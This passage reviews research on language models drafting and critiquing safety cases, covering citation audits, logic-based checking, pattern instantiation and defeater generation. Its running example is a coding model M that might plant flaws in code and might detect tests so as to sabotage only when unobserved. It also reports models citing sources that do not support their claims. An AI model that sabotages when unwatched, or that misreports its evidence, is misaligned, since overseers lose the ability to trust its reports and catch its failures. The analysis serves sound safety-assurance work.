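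Three audits cover newer models. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had models research questions on the web and write reports with citations. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examines answers to unsolved biomedical questions. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models sections of four clinical guidelines and told them to back every claim with a word-for-word quotation.

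| Cited text | Models | Sample | Judge | Full support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research reports | 11 closed models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 130 questions | A language model, calibrated on 50–100 judgements that people reviewed | 39–77% |
| Biomedical answers | GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 | 4,649 citations of real papers | GLM-5.1, reading only titles and abstracts | 37% |
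| Clinical answers with quotations | 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 222 questions | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13–78% |

The remaining claims are not all false. Onweller and colleagues, at the consultancy PwC, probably understate support. They applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. They also scored each citation separately, so two sources that support a claim only in combination would both fail. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier audit on a benchmark that supplied some of Onweller and colleagues' questions. That audit put citation accuracy at 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. Much of the gap between those figures and Onweller and colleagues' results may be due to the scoring.

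In the biomedical answers, another 47% of citations gave partial support, and 16% pointed to the wrong paper. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, classified 11% as pointing to the wrong paper. Neither judge would have detected support that appears only in the body of a paper.

The clinical audit is the best validated, because its judge agreed closely with two people on a sample of 70 cases (kappa of 0.86 and 0.81). Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37% of the claims. Most of the others added a small detail that was missing from the quotation. In one answer, the model recommended starting aspirin at 12 weeks of pregnancy and quoted a passage that recommends aspirin but gives no starting date. When another model searched the sections that Opus 5 had read, it found enough support to raise the figure to 85%. Opus 5 had mostly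 written claims that the guidelines support, but had quoted too little of the text to support them fully.

Newer models don't reliably do better on these tests. In the web research test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54%, down from 77% for Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 48%, down from 59% for GPT-5.2. On the clinical questions, scores for OpenAI's small models rose from 13% (GPT-4.1-mini) to 78% (GPT-5-mini), then fell to 60% (GPT-5.4-mini).

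Letting a model read more can make its support links less reliable, which is worrying for a safety case with 400 supporting documents. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the support rate fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three open-source research systems, each made up of several agents that pass notes to each other. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1–15% of sampled sentences, while an agent that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62%. GPT-5-mini, which judged the sentences, matched people's labels on only 76% of 50 test sentences, but the difference is too large for its errors to explain. A company drafting the case for M would probably benefit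 from having the model work through the test reports one at a time and keep the original wording available.

### Real evidence about the wrong thing

A real number attached to the wrong result is harder to catch than an invented one. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked 256 numbers in 18 research papers written by AI agents and found 53 results without proper support. Of these, 47 appeared in the agent's own files but belonged to another experiment, metric or run. One agent presented a standard deviation as an average error, and another reported the baseline's score as that of its new method.

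Searching the files for the number catches few of these errors, since it accepts 87–95% of the unsupported results. Claude Opus 5.5, a strong model, did better but still accepted 19 of the 47 misplaced numbers when given the same evidence as the human annotators. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also wrote a simple program that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the result files. The program and Opus 5.5 were right about 51 of the 52 numbers they both accepted, but the comparison included 129 results.

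Reviewers can make the check more specific by listing what must match between a claim and its evidence. *CONFIRM* (2026), a system for brain-imaging research, requires a cited study to match the claim's population, comparison, imaging method, outcome and direction of effect. For a claim about M, the list might be the model version, the kind of task, the test conditions, the measure and the result.

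Current models also exaggerate what a source covers. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026), GPT-6 and Claude models answered questions about whether anyone had already studied a research problem. For 40 problems from newly accepted papers, the models described 43 cited papers as nearly or fully answering the question, and 34 of those descriptions were wrong. When the same models checked the papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34. On a larger set of constructed questions, they rejected 120 of 138 wrong descriptions and kept 230 of 245 right ones.

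Separating drafting from checking therefore makes sense, even when one model does both. But a checker's score depends heavily on which errors the test contains. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, a threshold set to catch 90% of easy mismatches caught only 37% of the harder ones that people had labelled.

### Finding six bad links among 200

Suppose a model drafts the full case for M with 200 support links, each with a 97% chance of being good. On average, 200 × 0.03 = 6 links will be bad. If the errors are independent, the chance that the case contains none is 0.97^200, or about 0.2%. A precision of 97% is high compared with the results of these audits, though a drafter with a tidy set of company documents may do better than one searching the web.

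Spot checks are unlikely to find all six bad links. A reviewer who examines 20 links at random has a 47% chance of finding at least one bad link, and a reviewer who examines 198 still has a 6% chance of missing at least one.

A second model could check all 200 links first. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 64% of the unsupported numbers in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' sample and wrongly rejected about 5% of the supported ones. At those rates, it would flag four of the six bad links and about ten good ones. The reviewer would examine 14 links instead of 200, but two bad ones would remain among the 186 that passed.

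To find those two, the reviewer has to open the source for each link, find the passage, check that the version and conditions match the claim, and judge whether the evidence is strong enough. If each link takes ten minutes, all 200 would take about 33 hours. A reviewer with less time should start with the links that are essential to the top claim. Claim A has only one line of evidence, so a mistake there matters more than a mistake in a claim with three.

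People also miss faults, including ones that a lookup would catch. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. Software should do the lookups so that reviewers can concentrate on misplaced and insufficient evidence.

### Checking the argument with a logic program

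In hybrid checking, a model helps translate the argument into logic, and a conventional program then tests it. Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024) built a four-step system of this kind for assurance cases, described in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*.

1. For each statement, an engineer records an object, a property and an environment. For the top claim about M, these would be "model M", "safe" and "internal coding". A language model can suggest the entries, though Murugesan and colleagues describe this help as limited.
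2. A plug-in converts the whole case into a logic program. The top claim becomes a query, the steps of the argument become if-then rules, and the evidence becomes facts.
3. Engineers add rules that any sound case of this type should satisfy.
4. A solver called s(CASP) tries to derive the top claim and tests the added rules. If a derivation fails, the user can run the opposite query to get an explanation.

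Consistency rules forbid certain combinations, such as "has no vulnerabilities" and "has residual security risks" for the same software. Adequacy rules list properties that must occur together. In a drone example, the software had to meet its intent, be correct and be harmless. Completeness rules require the same property of every item of a type. The same example required every assessment to be complete, and the solver identified the security assessment as lacking that property.

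An adequacy rule for M could require that the tests behind Claim A used the version the company plans to deploy. With this rule, the solver would flag the misplaced 10,000 tasks if the formal entries included version numbers. If the translator had written "M" for both versions, the solver would treat them as the same object and not flag the error.

Once the rules exist, the solver can apply them to the whole case after every revision, which would be tedious for a human reviewer. Murugesan and colleagues report positive feedback from people who write and evaluate cases in avionics and nuclear power, but they don't count how many flaws the method found or missed.

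A failed check can also result from an incomplete citation. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) ran a similar test on written reasoning problems and found 230 conclusions that did not follow from the premises cited for them. Many did follow from the full set of premises. One writer had cited a single premise where the conclusion needed two. In the case for M, such a failure might mean only that an arrow is missing from the diagram.

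A successful check establishes that the top claim follows from the formal entries and that the case breaks none of the rules. The solver does not check the test reports themselves, so a fabricated report entered as a fact passes just as a real one would. It also cannot detect a qualification dropped in translation, like those in Bloomfield's test, or a hazard that no rule covers. An engineer could add a rule that Claim A needs at least 10,000 clean tasks, and the solver would enforce it, but the engineer would still have to justify the number.

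## Drafting a safety argument

Someone drafting a safety argument has to choose the claims, break each into smaller claims and find evidence for them. Researchers have handed this work to software in four main ways, which differ in how much a person has to prepare.

| Method | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A description of the system, sometimes with the rules of GSN | A complete draft, including its structure |
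| Filling in a pattern | A template for the argument and facts about the system | The template with its blanks filled in |
| Synthesis from theories | A formal top claim, a description of the system, rules of argument, known defeaters and evidence | An argument that a logic program derives from the rules |
| Agent pipeline | A requirement, a short product description and a searchable collection of documents | A draft that refers to documents the agent found |

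Language models usually return the draft as structured prose, which is an indented list of labelled goals, strategies and solutions. People or tools can then redraw it as a GSN diagram.

### Prompting from a description

The simplest method is to describe the system and ask for a safety case. In *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation*, Sivakumar, Shan and colleagues (2023) tried this with GPT-4, now a very old model. They first asked it 19 questions about GSN. Two graduate students rated the answers 1.44 on average, on a scale from 1 (completely accurate) to 5 (inaccurate), which the researchers equate with a grade of A.

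GPT-4 then had to recreate two small published safety cases, one for an X-ray machine (9 elements) and one for a car component that detects road conditions from tyre noise (14 elements). The basic prompt explained what a safety case is, which format to use, what the system was and what the case should show. Other versions added facts about the system, the rules of GSN with an example, or both. Four runs of each version for each case produced 32 drafts.

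Three people rated how closely the drafts matched the originals, from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect). The averages were 3.0 for the tyre component and 3.4 for the X-ray machine. Adding facts about the system improved the tyre drafts' rating from 3.5 to 2.8. Their score on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning changed little, from 0.90 out of 1 without those facts to 0.88 with them.

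The raters often found GPT-4's additions reasonable. In one X-ray draft, GPT-4 added a goal about compliance with safety standards, supported by "compliance certification documents" and "training records and operation manuals". Sivakumar and colleagues count this as a useful idea that a human author might have missed. But that version of the prompt contained no detailed facts about the machine, so GPT-4 had no information about whether the documents existed. Listing them as evidence to look for would be useful, but a finished case that cited them would be relying on hallucinated support.

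### Filling in a pattern

Engineers often start from an assurance case pattern, a template based on earlier successful cases that has blanks for the details of a new system. Odu, Belle and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, rewrote such patterns as short logical statements for a language model to follow. An invented pattern for model M might look like this in their format:

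```
Goal(G1, "{System} is safe to use as {role}")
Strategy(S1, "Argue over each identified hazard")
Goal(G2, "{Hazard} is sufficiently unlikely to cause harm")
Solution(Sn1, "{Evidence}")
SupportedBy(G1, [S1], 0)
SupportedBy(S1, [G2], 1)
SupportedBy(G2, [Sn1], 2)
HasMultiplicity(S1, [G2], 1 of *)
```

The number at the end of each "SupportedBy" line is the depth in the tree. The last line allows any number of hazards, as long as there is at least one. The prompt would also describe M's job and give the results of the test tasks and the review trial. A model might return this draft:

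```
G1: Model M is safe to use as an internal coding agent
  S1: Argue over each identified hazard
    G2: Planted flaws are sufficiently unlikely to cause harm
      Sn1: 10,000 test tasks with no sabotage
      Sn2: Review trial in which reviewers caught 46 of 50 flaws
    G3: Leaks of company code are sufficiently unlikely to cause harm
      Sn3: Access control audit
```

The second hazard is a sensible addition, but the prompt doesn't mention an access control audit. The model should have marked G3 as undeveloped, GSN's label for a claim that still lacks support. The draft also repeats the pattern's word "sufficiently" without stating how unlikely harm has to be.

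Odu and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo on four systems that already had human-written cases of 24 to 27 elements. They varied the contents of the prompt over nine experiments, with five runs each. The table shows GPT-4o's median similarity in meaning to the human case, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| System | One-line request | Pattern and worked example | The same, plus notes on GSN and facts about the system |
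|---|---|---|---|
| Drone collision avoidance | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Underwater robot | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Infusion pump | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Messaging server | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

For the drone system, the score was almost as high without the facts, probably because much of the pattern's wording appears unchanged in the finished case. The infusion pump is more informative, since its pattern had 21 blanks and the score more than doubled once GPT-4o had the extra information. A character-by-character comparison was less favourable, giving 0.79 for the drone system, 0.26 for the pump and 0.10 for the messaging server with everything in the prompt.

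The models had trouble with instructions like "1 of *". For the underwater robot, the human case had 24 elements, GPT-4 Turbo's draft had 18 and GPT-4o's had 42. Where the human authors had three branches, GPT-4 Turbo wrote one. GPT-4o wrote all three and also developed two that the human authors had left undeveloped. The longer draft may have been more useful, but extra elements lower a draft's score for resemblance to the human case.

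*SmartGSN* (2024) presents an online tool for this method. The user chooses one of the same two models, supplies a pattern and facts about the system, and then refines the draft. Odu and colleagues likewise recommend a semi-automatic process, because they think the models still fall short of human experts.

### Recreating a case for Baidu Apollo

In *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo* (2025), Odu, Belle and Wang applied the same method to a safety case they had written themselves. Apollo is Baidu's open-source self-driving software, and the case covers the component that predicts where nearby vehicles and pedestrians will go. They listed five functions of the component and put "wrongly" in front of each to get five malfunctions. They then considered seven driving situations and arrived at four safety goals, such as preventing collisions at junctions. The finished case had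 38 GSN elements.

GPT-4o tried in five runs to recreate a case that the researchers had written. Its average similarity to the original was 0.21 with a one-line request and 0.82 with a pattern, a worked example, notes on Goal Structuring Notation and facts about the system. But those facts included material that the researchers had produced while writing their case, so GPT-4o did not have to do much of the analysis itself.

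The human case is also a weak standard. The researchers had no real-time driving data, and Apollo's developers had not reviewed the case. The case assumes that the component has shown no erroneous behaviour and requires an average prediction error of at most one millimetre, although real systems that predict traffic are typically off by tens of centimetres or more. A draft with a perfect score would have contained the same requirement.

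### Deriving the argument from theories

CLARISSA, a project funded by the American defence research agency DARPA, relies much less on language models. It builds on Assurance 2.0, a stricter form of Claims-Arguments-Evidence developed by Bloomfield and John Rushby. *Enabling Theory-based Continuous Assurance* (Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) describes CLARISSA's "synthesis assistant", a logic-based program that assembles a case from reusable pieces of argument called theories.

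A theory specifies the sub-claims that establish a claim, the conditions under which the reasoning applies, the evidence that the user must supply, and the known defeaters. Experts can examine it once, before anyone uses it. For Claim B, a theory might allow a review trial to support a claim about human review if the planted flaws resemble real ones, the reviewers worked under normal conditions, and the sample was large enough. Each condition becomes a sub-claim that needs evidence. The company has only the result of 46 out of 50, so the missing evidence would be easy to see.

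The assistant needs five inputs:

1. the top claim in formal language
2. a description of the system and its documents
3. the theories
4. possible defeaters
5. the available evidence

The tool works down from the top claim by applying rules. For example, one rule splits a claim about meeting requirements into a claim about functional requirements and another about the rest. The tool produces a diagram with a written summary. In the wider set of tools, a language model can translate claims into logic. In Bloomfield's test of this step, Gemini altered or lost part of the meaning of 13% of claims.

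This method makes it easier to keep a case up to date. In one demonstration, a programmer's change made the software depend on log4j, a code library with a known vulnerability. The tools detected the change and repeated the security analysis, which showed that a required property no longer held. The assistant then wrote a defeater and attached it to the affected claim.

According to Bloomfield, reviewers could concentrate on whether the theories are valid and relevant, because the rest is "knitting". The program can also list evidence that the argument doesn't use, which could reveal that a draft uses evidence selectively. But Bloomfield concedes that theories are hard to understand and that each case needs specific ones. Neither Bloomfield nor Varadarajan and colleagues compare the resulting cases with ones written by hand.

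For AI models, the main obstacle is that the assistant lacks accepted theories to apply. Assurance 2.0 can still help people organise their reasoning about AI. Bloomfield and Rushby mention in *Assurance 2.0* that reviewers convened by Arcadia Impact used the framework to structure an outside review of Google DeepMind's case that its models lacked certain dangerous capabilities.

### Agents that search for the evidence

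The three methods so far rely on people to collect the evidence. Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) use an agent to search for it in *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*. They tested the agent on a wildfire detector made by Catalink, a small company that must show that the product meets the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The company carries out the assessment itself for this type of product.

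The agent receives one legal requirement and a product description of less than 1,800 characters. It searches the company's design documents, test reports and audit records, revises its queries based on what it finds, and stops when it judges that it has enough. It then writes a tree of claims, arguments and evidence. Its instructions are to base claims on evidence and state gaps explicitly. The agent uses Qwen3-Coder-30B, which is small enough to run on local computers, so confidential documents do not have to go to an outside company.

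The agent wrote 70 assurance cases for seven requirements. Of their 356 pieces of evidence, 307 (86%) referred to a source, and Ikhwantri and colleagues suggest treating the other 49 as signs of missing documentation. Leaving a gap is more useful than inventing a report, though the agent may have failed to find some documents that exist. The 307 references were to only 42 different source entries, 20 of which lacked a proper file extension. The 86% measures how often the agent gave a reference and, as Ikhwantri and colleagues acknowledge, does not show that the evidence is correct or that the case is valid.

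They also trained BERT, a small language model, on the generated cases to judge whether one statement supports another. It was right on 88% of 24 test pairs drawn from an independent audit of the detector. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 96%. Some training examples of missing support paired evidence with unrelated claims, and these mismatches are easier to recognise than evidence that is relevant but insufficient.

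Catalink's product owner, who co-wrote the paper, then reviewed a sample of the checker's decisions. For the version that scored 88%, the product owner considered only 42% of the decisions technically correct. The study includes no expert rating of the 70 cases themselves, so it shows that an agent can produce cases with references, but not whether those cases are any good.

### The NASA review

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman of NASA's Langley Research Center asked whether any science supported the growing interest in using language models for assurance arguments. They found 14 works on language models and assurance cases. Seven proposed generating arguments or parts of them, six proposed generating defeaters, and four proposed translating parts of an argument into formal language; some proposed more than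 one use. Only eight of the 14 described a test of whether the method works.

Those tests were of three kinds, and some works used more than one.

- Four works quizzed models about notation. Graydon and Lehman object that the answers are in manuals available online. They also see a confusion between a thing and its representation, which they illustrate with a variation on René Magritte's painting of a pipe: a picture of an aeroplane is not an aeroplane. Likewise, a safety argument is not simply a big tree.
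- Six works checked whether models could reproduce arguments or defeaters written by people. The human examples were older than the models' training cutoffs, so the models may have seen them in training. They were also small examples from academic papers, whereas aviation standards require a great deal that such papers leave out.
- Other tests compared models or prompts with one another. These can show which does best, but they usually rely on the same human examples and so have the same weaknesses.

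Graydon and Lehman conclude that there is no evidence that language models can draft full safety arguments in any field. They expect models to struggle with unusual cases and to repeat faults in their training data. One of their examples is a Google search about safety cases for "PES", which presumably meant programmable electronic systems. Google's AI overview took it to mean personal protective equipment. It gave a plausible outline of a safety case, then recommended masks and gloves.

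Graydon and Lehman's other objections concern the people who use the tools. An engineer who receives a draft has to supervise instead of write, and nobody knows how well engineers do that. The tools should be judged by the quality of the whole process, including whether people still notice counterevidence and ask for more tests. Graydon and Lehman list 14 such questions. They also want a fairer comparison, because engineers given good patterns and checklists might do as well as engineers given a language model. They doubt the savings too, because thinking takes most of the effort and a model mostly saves typing.

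### Replies from tool builders

In response to the NASA report, Parasoft, which sells software testing tools, says language models are useful for drafting safety cases as long as developers restrict them to verifiable sources. This restriction partly addresses the worry that models make things up, but a model can still misuse real sources, as the citation audits showed.

A presentation at the same meeting of the Software Certification Consortium (2025) argued that assurance cases can be large, informal and prone to error, and that language models make it possible to analyse them with little effort. Bloomfield, who also spoke there, took a position closer to NASA's, arguing that people struggle with safety cases partly because they are trying to understand the system, so automation should take over the paperwork and leave the work of understanding to people. Bloomfield also called for shared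 benchmarks and studies of different users.

Newer work has met some of the objections.

| Objection | Newer work |
|---|---|
| Quiz answers are online | Mostly met. Odu and colleagues and Ikhwantri and colleagues test whole drafts instead. |
| Models may have memorised the examples | Largely met by Catalink's confidential documents and partly by the new Apollo case, although Apollo's code and the patterns were public. |
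| The examples are too small | Not met. The Apollo case has 38 elements, and Catalink's 70 cases average about five pieces of evidence each. |
| A diagram is not an argument | Partly met in principle by theories, which state why a step is valid. The experiments still score resemblance or references. |
| Nobody has studied the people involved | Not met. No study compares engineers using a model with engineers using patterns and checklists. |
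| Savings are doubtful | Not met. None of the experiments measures the time needed to produce an acceptable case. |

Odu and colleagues' 2024 results also provide some evidence against memorisation. All of their human-written cases had appeared in published papers, yet GPT-4o's drafts resembled them very little when the prompt was only a one-line request. A longer prompt might have triggered recall, so the results do not rule out memorisation.

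All the models in these drafting experiments are much weaker than today's best. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes with notation and keep better track of branches. But using a stronger model would not fix a test that scores drafts by how closely they resemble a poor reference case.

None of these experiments involved drafting a safety case about a language model. The closest are the cases for Apollo and for the eye-disease system in Odu and colleagues' worked example. Both systems use machine learning for a narrow task. Lee and colleagues propose a "Safety Case Builder" for AI systems, which would turn risk assessments into an initial case and update it after each round of testing, but they do not test a model in that role.

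### Structure, hazards and sufficient evidence

Language models are good at drafting the parts of a safety case that resemble other safety cases. Given a pattern, even GPT-4o could arrange goals and strategies in a sensible order, and GPT-4 suggested standard concerns that an engineer might have forgotten. A draft for model M would probably include leaked passwords, insecure code and failures of human review, because people have often written about these risks. Such a list helps an engineer who is starting from nothing, but it gives little assurance that the draft covers a hazard specific to M.

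Good structure can also make a draft look more reliable than it is. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* warns that generated cases could be hard to tell from human ones, especially when the safety requirements are very large. A reviewer therefore can't rely on awkward writing or a missing branch to show that nobody has thought about the evidence.

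Models do worse with evidence that is specific to one system. They can describe the kind of test report a claim needs, but the report has to exist and the model has to find it. Searching company files helps, as in Catalink's case. But if the company never ran the test, the right output is a blank space and a request for the test.

Deciding how much evidence is enough is harder still. One measure that Varadarajan and colleagues use compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false:

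weight of evidence = log [P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)].

For Claim A, we assume that the checking software raises no false alarms. If M never plants flaws, all 10,000 tasks are certain to be clean. If M plants flaws in 0.1% of tasks, the chance of a clean run is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.00005, and the weight (using natural logarithms) is about 10, which is strong evidence. But if M can detect every test and plants flaws only when it detects none, a clean run is also certain. The weight is then log(1/1) = 0, so the clean run provides no evidence against this alternative.

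A language model can do this calculation easily, but the company has to decide how seriously to take the second alternative.

Adding more claims does not solve the problem. Varadarajan and colleagues favour a cautious rule in which the doubt about a claim is the sum of the doubts about the claims it depends on. If the top claim depends on 30 claims, each with a 1% chance of being false, the doubt about it is 30%. A model can expand an argument from 18 elements to 42 in seconds, but if the new claims are all necessary, someone has to support each one. The company would do better to have the model draft the structure and list the tests each claim needs, and have its engineers set the pass marks before they see the results.

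## Finding flaws in a safety argument

Researchers have asked language models to criticise safety arguments by objecting to single claims or reviewing whole cases. Either way, the hard part is scoring the answers without a complete list of the real flaws.

### Prompting a model to object

*CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) uses the simplest prompt. Gohar and Lutz told the model to act as an expert safety analyst, gave it one claim at a time and asked for every distinct defeater. They gave it no diagram, evidence or description of the system.

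A prompt can also specify the form of the answer. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2024) explain that in Eliminative Argumentation an objection to a claim starts with "Unless" and an objection to evidence starts with "But". GPT-4 Turbo did well on their questions about the notation, but the NASA review dismissed this kind of quiz.

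For a review of the whole case, Yu and colleagues gave the model the rules of GSN, the case in structured prose and one of four criteria from the GSN standard:

- Comprehension: can a reader trace each claim to its evidence?
- Well-formedness: are there loops, duplicate labels or claims without support?
- Expressive sufficiency: is the wording complete and unambiguous?
- Criticism and defeat: are the premises together enough for the conclusion, and what would defeat them?

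The model scored the case from 1 (no errors) to 5 (full of errors) and suggested improvements. A longer prompt told it to name each faulty element, explain the problem and propose a repair. The longest prompt also included another case and a person's review of it.

The table shows what the two approaches might produce for model M. The outputs are invented, but several of the bad ones are based on mistakes researchers have seen.

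| Task | Output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Object to Claim A | "Unless M spreads a flaw over several tasks, each harmless on its own" | Useful, if the company checked the 10,000 tasks one at a time |
| Object to Claim A | "Unless the tests were inadequate" | Generic, because it fits any claim that rests on tests |
| Object to Claim A | "Unless the company cuts its safety budget" | Generic and far-fetched |
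| Object to Claim B | "Unless reviewers looked harder because they knew it was a trial" | Useful, and the company can find out what it told them |
| Review well-formedness | "Claim B has no evidence" | Wrong, because the review trial supports it |
| Review expressive sufficiency | "The report on the review trial is missing" | Wrong, because the report exists and the company left it out of the prompt |
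| Review criticism and defeat | "The four sabotaged test tasks contradict Claim A" | Wrong, because the test tasks were clean and the four missed flaws come from the review trial |

A model that sees one claim at a time can't judge how much an objection matters. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a safety case with a table of defeaters (reasons the argument might fail). Many of them would defeat the case if it relied only on the AI being incapable of harm, but they matter less because it also relies on oversight and other safeguards. Similarly, a flaw spread over several tasks could refute Claim A, but the top claim might still hold if reviewers would notice the parts combining.

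### Comparing a model's objections with people's

Gohar and Lutz tested their prompt on GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model. People had written 103 defeaters to 61 claims about the machine protection system at CERN, which protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams. They had also written 20 to six claims about a drone's battery. GPT-3.5 fully matched more than half of these 123 defeaters, partly matched more than a third, and missed 17, or about 14%.

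Many of the defeaters that GPT-3.5 missed were doubts about an unstated assumption in the claim. For example, one CERN claim relied on the assumption that the equipment should monitor a particular 10 MHz signal. The human analysts asked whether that was the right signal, since a similar one might mislead the equipment, but GPT-3.5 did not generate this defeater. This gap is worrying because the most serious doubt about model M also concerns an unstated assumption, that the tests resemble real use.

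When asked for more objections about the drone's battery, GPT-3.5 gave five reasonable ones that people had overlooked. One was that the drone might use extra power to avoid interference such as bird attacks, which do happen. It also gave redundant and far-fetched ones, such as budget constraints. Gohar and Lutz don't report how many of the suggestions were useless. A model that lists enough objections will match many of the human ones, so the high recall is hard to interpret.

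*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025), from the University of Toronto, examines precision more closely. GPT-4 generated 171 defeaters for parts of two large assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for CERN's machine protection system. Each defeater had to specify the flaw, where in the argument it lay and why it mattered. About 52% were concrete in all three parts, and about 5% were irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair. The remaining 43% or so were too vague in at least one part or needed fixing.

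Eight practitioners then used the method while developing assurance cases, and added about 32% of the generated defeaters to those cases. In this study, about 23% of the defeaters came only from people and about 30% only from the model. The practitioners valued the model most as a sanity check after their own first pass.

Viger argues that this use is fairly safe, because an invented defeater creates false doubt rather than the false confidence that invented evidence creates. That is true of any single defeater, but less so of a long list. Engineers who reject two of every three suggestions have less time for the serious ones. A case with 171 answered objections also looks well tested, even if the objection that matters is missing.

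### Experts who agree no better than chance

The 52% figure depends on how people judge what counts as concrete. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) examined how well two of the Toronto study's reviewers agreed. The reviewers had scored each part of a defeater as 0 (absent or unacceptable), 1 (generic) or 2 (specific and reasonable).

One cruise control defeater was that nobody had analysed the inner workings of the radar and its machine learning system. It scored 1 for "what", because the doubt was vague, and 0 for "where", because it was not tied to a particular claim. It scored 2 for "why", because without such an analysis engineers may not predict how the system could fail.

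The table gives Cohen's kappa for the two reviewers.

| Case | What | Where | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control (75 defeaters) | 0.383 | 0.442 | −0.024 |
| CERN machine protection (97 defeaters) | 0.167 | 0.329 | 0.147 |

The lowest value is for the "why" part of the cruise control defeaters. The reviewers gave the same score to 42 of the 75, so their observed agreement was 0.56. The first reviewer gave one 0, 19 ones and 55 twos. The second gave one 0, 24 ones and 50 twos. Agreement by chance would therefore be

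expected agreement = (1 × 1 + 19 × 24 + 55 × 50) / 75² = 3,207 / 5,625 ≈ 0.570,

and

kappa = (0.560 − 0.570) / (1 − 0.570) ≈ −0.024.

The two experts gave the same score to 42 defeaters, but they would have agreed on about 43 if each had assigned the same numbers of zeros, ones and twos at random. This lack of agreement is not visible in the averages because the experts gave the top score to similar shares of the defeaters, 73% and 67%.

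Kappa can be low even when raters often agree if both give mostly top scores, because chance agreement is then high. Still, the result is no evidence that the two experts applied the same standard. The "why" part is also the closest these ratings come to measuring whether the objection is sound.

By contrast, the two people who compared GPT-3.5's defeaters with human ones for Gohar and Lutz reached a kappa of 0.81. People seem to find it much easier to agree on whether two objections make the same point than on whether an objection is any good.

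### A classifier that predicts the raters

Rohlinger and colleagues hoped to make the ratings more objective with a classifier. It predicts a defeater's scores for "what" and "why" from its text, which BERT turns into numbers, and from measures of how closely the defeater resembles parts of the assurance case. They trained it almost entirely on defeaters whose scores the experts agreed on and tested it on 92 others, nearly all of which the experts had disagreed about. Its average F1 was 0.84.

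That score is much less impressive than it looks, because a prediction seems to count as right if it matches either expert. When one expert gives a 1 and the other a 2, both answers would count as right. This would explain why the score is well above the classifier's scores against each expert separately, which range from 0.43 to 0.69.

The classifier gave the top score in 169 of 184 judgements. The published counts and kappas imply that always giving the top score would have matched at least one expert in 171 of the 184 (93%).

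Even a perfect score would show only that the classifier predicts what these experts think. For example, one objection is that reviewers looked harder in M's trial because they knew it was a trial. This is sound if the company told them, but not if it slipped the 50 flaws into their ordinary work. The company's records show which it did, but the classifier is given only the text of the objection and the case.

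### Reviewing a whole case

Yu and colleagues tested the review prompts on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model reviewed four human-written assurance cases against four criteria. The cases included the Apollo case and cases for an infusion pump and a messaging server. They used three versions of the prompt and ran each combination five times, for a total of 960 reviews.

There was no answer key, so two of the researchers agreed on guidelines after rating a sample, and one of them then rated all 960 reviews. Usefulness is how much a review would help the person developing the case, and coherence is how free it is of invented or nonsensical statements. Both scales run from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and the table shows scores averaged over the four criteria.

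| Model | Usefulness: basic prompt | With steps | With steps and example | Coherence: basic prompt | With steps | With steps and example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.4 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The basic prompt often produced reviews that were too vague to act on, and adding the steps made every model's reviews more useful. Yu and colleagues also recommend including the example, but their figures only partly support this. With the example, the reviews were better explained, but they were slightly less useful for all four models.

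The models were more useful for checking form than for judging substance. With the steps, DeepSeek-R1's usefulness score was 1.55 for well-formedness and 2.70 for criticism and defeat, where lower is better. One of its better defeaters was that the Apollo case uses the same operating logs to support two different claims, and the logs might not be comprehensive enough for both.

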